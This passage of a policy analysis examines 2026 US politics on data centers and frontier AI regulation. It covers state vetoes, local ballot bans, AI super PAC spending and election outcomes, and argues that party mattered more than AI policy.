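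Some supporters of the moratorium made populist arguments. *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto* (Budion, 2026) quotes one as saying that there was money to be made but not "by the people in Jay". In the House debate, supporters warned about electric bills, grid capacity and fresh water. Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican, replied that data centers mattered for national security. Nobody quoted in the article argued about whether AI models were safe. If the moratorium had become law, it would have had little effect on frontier AI, because developers could have built in the many states with no such limit.

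Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, also vetoed state rules on data centers. One of his deputies later urged Congress to pass such rules, as Robinson (2026) reported in *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*.

### Local campaigns and ballot measures

Opponents of data centers have had more success locally than in state legislatures. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, estimated that this opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Companies may still build some of these projects, at the same site or elsewhere, so the opposition probably reduced total computing power by much less than the projects would have added.

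On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, and all but one went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in towns such as Granville and Urbana and 25-megawatt limits in others. Eight Maine towns also approved bans, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. Counts of the states involved vary, perhaps because news outlets included different measures.

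The people behind these campaigns were varied. Conserve Ohio, which helped ten cities and villages amend their charters, describes a movement with members from both parties. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several of its measures won about 70% of the vote or more. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses the years of work by Black environmental organizers. Data centers divided Maine's legislators by party, but the issue could still unite voters in a town. Dover-Foxcroft, a conservative town in Maine, considered a six-month ban although a data center was unlikely to come there, according to *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026).

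None of the measures Trapnell described would require anyone to test an AI model. Voters talked about water, electricity, land and noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists local control and the speed of the industry's expansion. A town can control what people build on its land but has no practical way to regulate a model that a company trains in another state, so it would be unfair to fault the campaigns for not requiring tests.

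State legislatures can regulate frontier AI, but opposition to data centers has not led them to do so. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws without a data-center campaign behind them. Legislators in Maine and Florida who took up data centers wrote rules about data centers rather than frontier models. Anton Leicht's warning that popular anger would not lead to rules on frontier models has so far been correct in the states.

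### Super PACs for and against regulation

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Some of their rivals and allies spent money in state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

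The two networks spent the most on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

Leading the Future defeated Bores, who had written a frontier AI law, and other state legislators may have noticed. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so the district's voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation. Public First also outspent Leading the Future, so the result is not evidence that the industry can win simply by spending more.

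After that primary the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so its overall win record is nearly meaningless. The overall record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI committees modeled themselves, is also misleading. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

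### Party, prices and AI in the results

The table covers seven general-election races in which one or both sides of the AI dispute had spent money, some of it in the primaries. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The safety side includes Public First and the Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

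| Race | Light-regulation side | Safety side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
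| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R), over an independent |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats won all six races in which they had a candidate, regardless of which side of the AI dispute had helped them. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates friendly to the AI industry, Singer and Marques should have done better. Seven races are too few to rule out a smaller effect from AI policy.

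AI may still have hurt some Republicans. Andrews used the industry's largest investment in a competitive general election against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline", and won by about four points. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. But the crypto industry had spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, and the result doesn't show how many votes were decided by data centers. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, described losses by rich donors and self-funded candidates well beyond AI, including Elon Musk's choice in Texas.

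Ruddock, who opposes the industry's expansion, says statewide elections rarely depend on one issue and points to other concerns, including the cost of groceries, corruption and violence by immigration agents. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gave anger over data centers more credit for the Democratic victories. The polls support Ruddock's view, since very few voters named AI as their main concern. Data centers could still matter to voters as an example of high prices. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new Democratic senator, linked them to the cost of living, and James Talarico, the new Democratic senator from Texas, wants to end a sales-tax exemption that could cost the state $3.3 billion.

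The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think about data centers because they were about nothing else. However, most were held in places where someone was already worried enough to put the question on the ballot. The next clearest evidence comes from Georgia's elections for its Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, when power bills and data centers were a central issue, and gained a third in 2026. They now control the commission for the first time since 1996. The commission can decide who pays for a data center's electricity, but it has no authority over the models that run there.

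### Legislatures without a 60-vote rule

The US Senate's 60-vote rule explains less of this record than one might expect, because four of the state bills won at least 60% of their state's senators. SB 53 won the votes of 29 of 40 senators in California, the RAISE Act 58 of 63 in New York, Florida's AI Bill of Rights 35 of 40, and the Maine moratorium exactly 60%. The bills that failed were stopped by a Speaker, a governor or pressure from the White House, and bills in Congress can be stopped in similar ways.

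The comparison has a flaw, because sponsors write bills for the legislature they are in. Wiener needed Newsom's signature but no Republican votes, so he could ignore objections that Ted Cruz would have forced him to address. One party controlled the legislature and the governor's office in California and New York, but no party will control both Congress and the presidency in 2027.

It is harder still to judge what populists contributed, because most state legislators are known for only a few bills, while national politicians leave thousands of speeches that researchers can code. DeSantis attacks technology companies in language similar to Steve Bannon's, but he is also a governor defending his state's powers. If DeSantis counts as a populist, then a right-wing populist won over every Florida Democrat who voted on SB 482 in March. That would be a left-right majority for a user-protection rule,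 but the vote does not show that the Democrats were populists. No one who is clearly a populist sponsored a frontier AI law in California or New York.

Florida and Maine will soon provide a better test, since the leaders who stopped both bills are leaving their posts. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that Sam Garrison, who succeeded Perez as Speaker in November, urged the Florida House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent. Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause on data-center construction. If similar bills pass in 2027, that will be good evidence that opposition from the outgoing leaders mattered more than a lack of votes, though a new governor in Florida could still veto a bill DeSantis wanted to sign.
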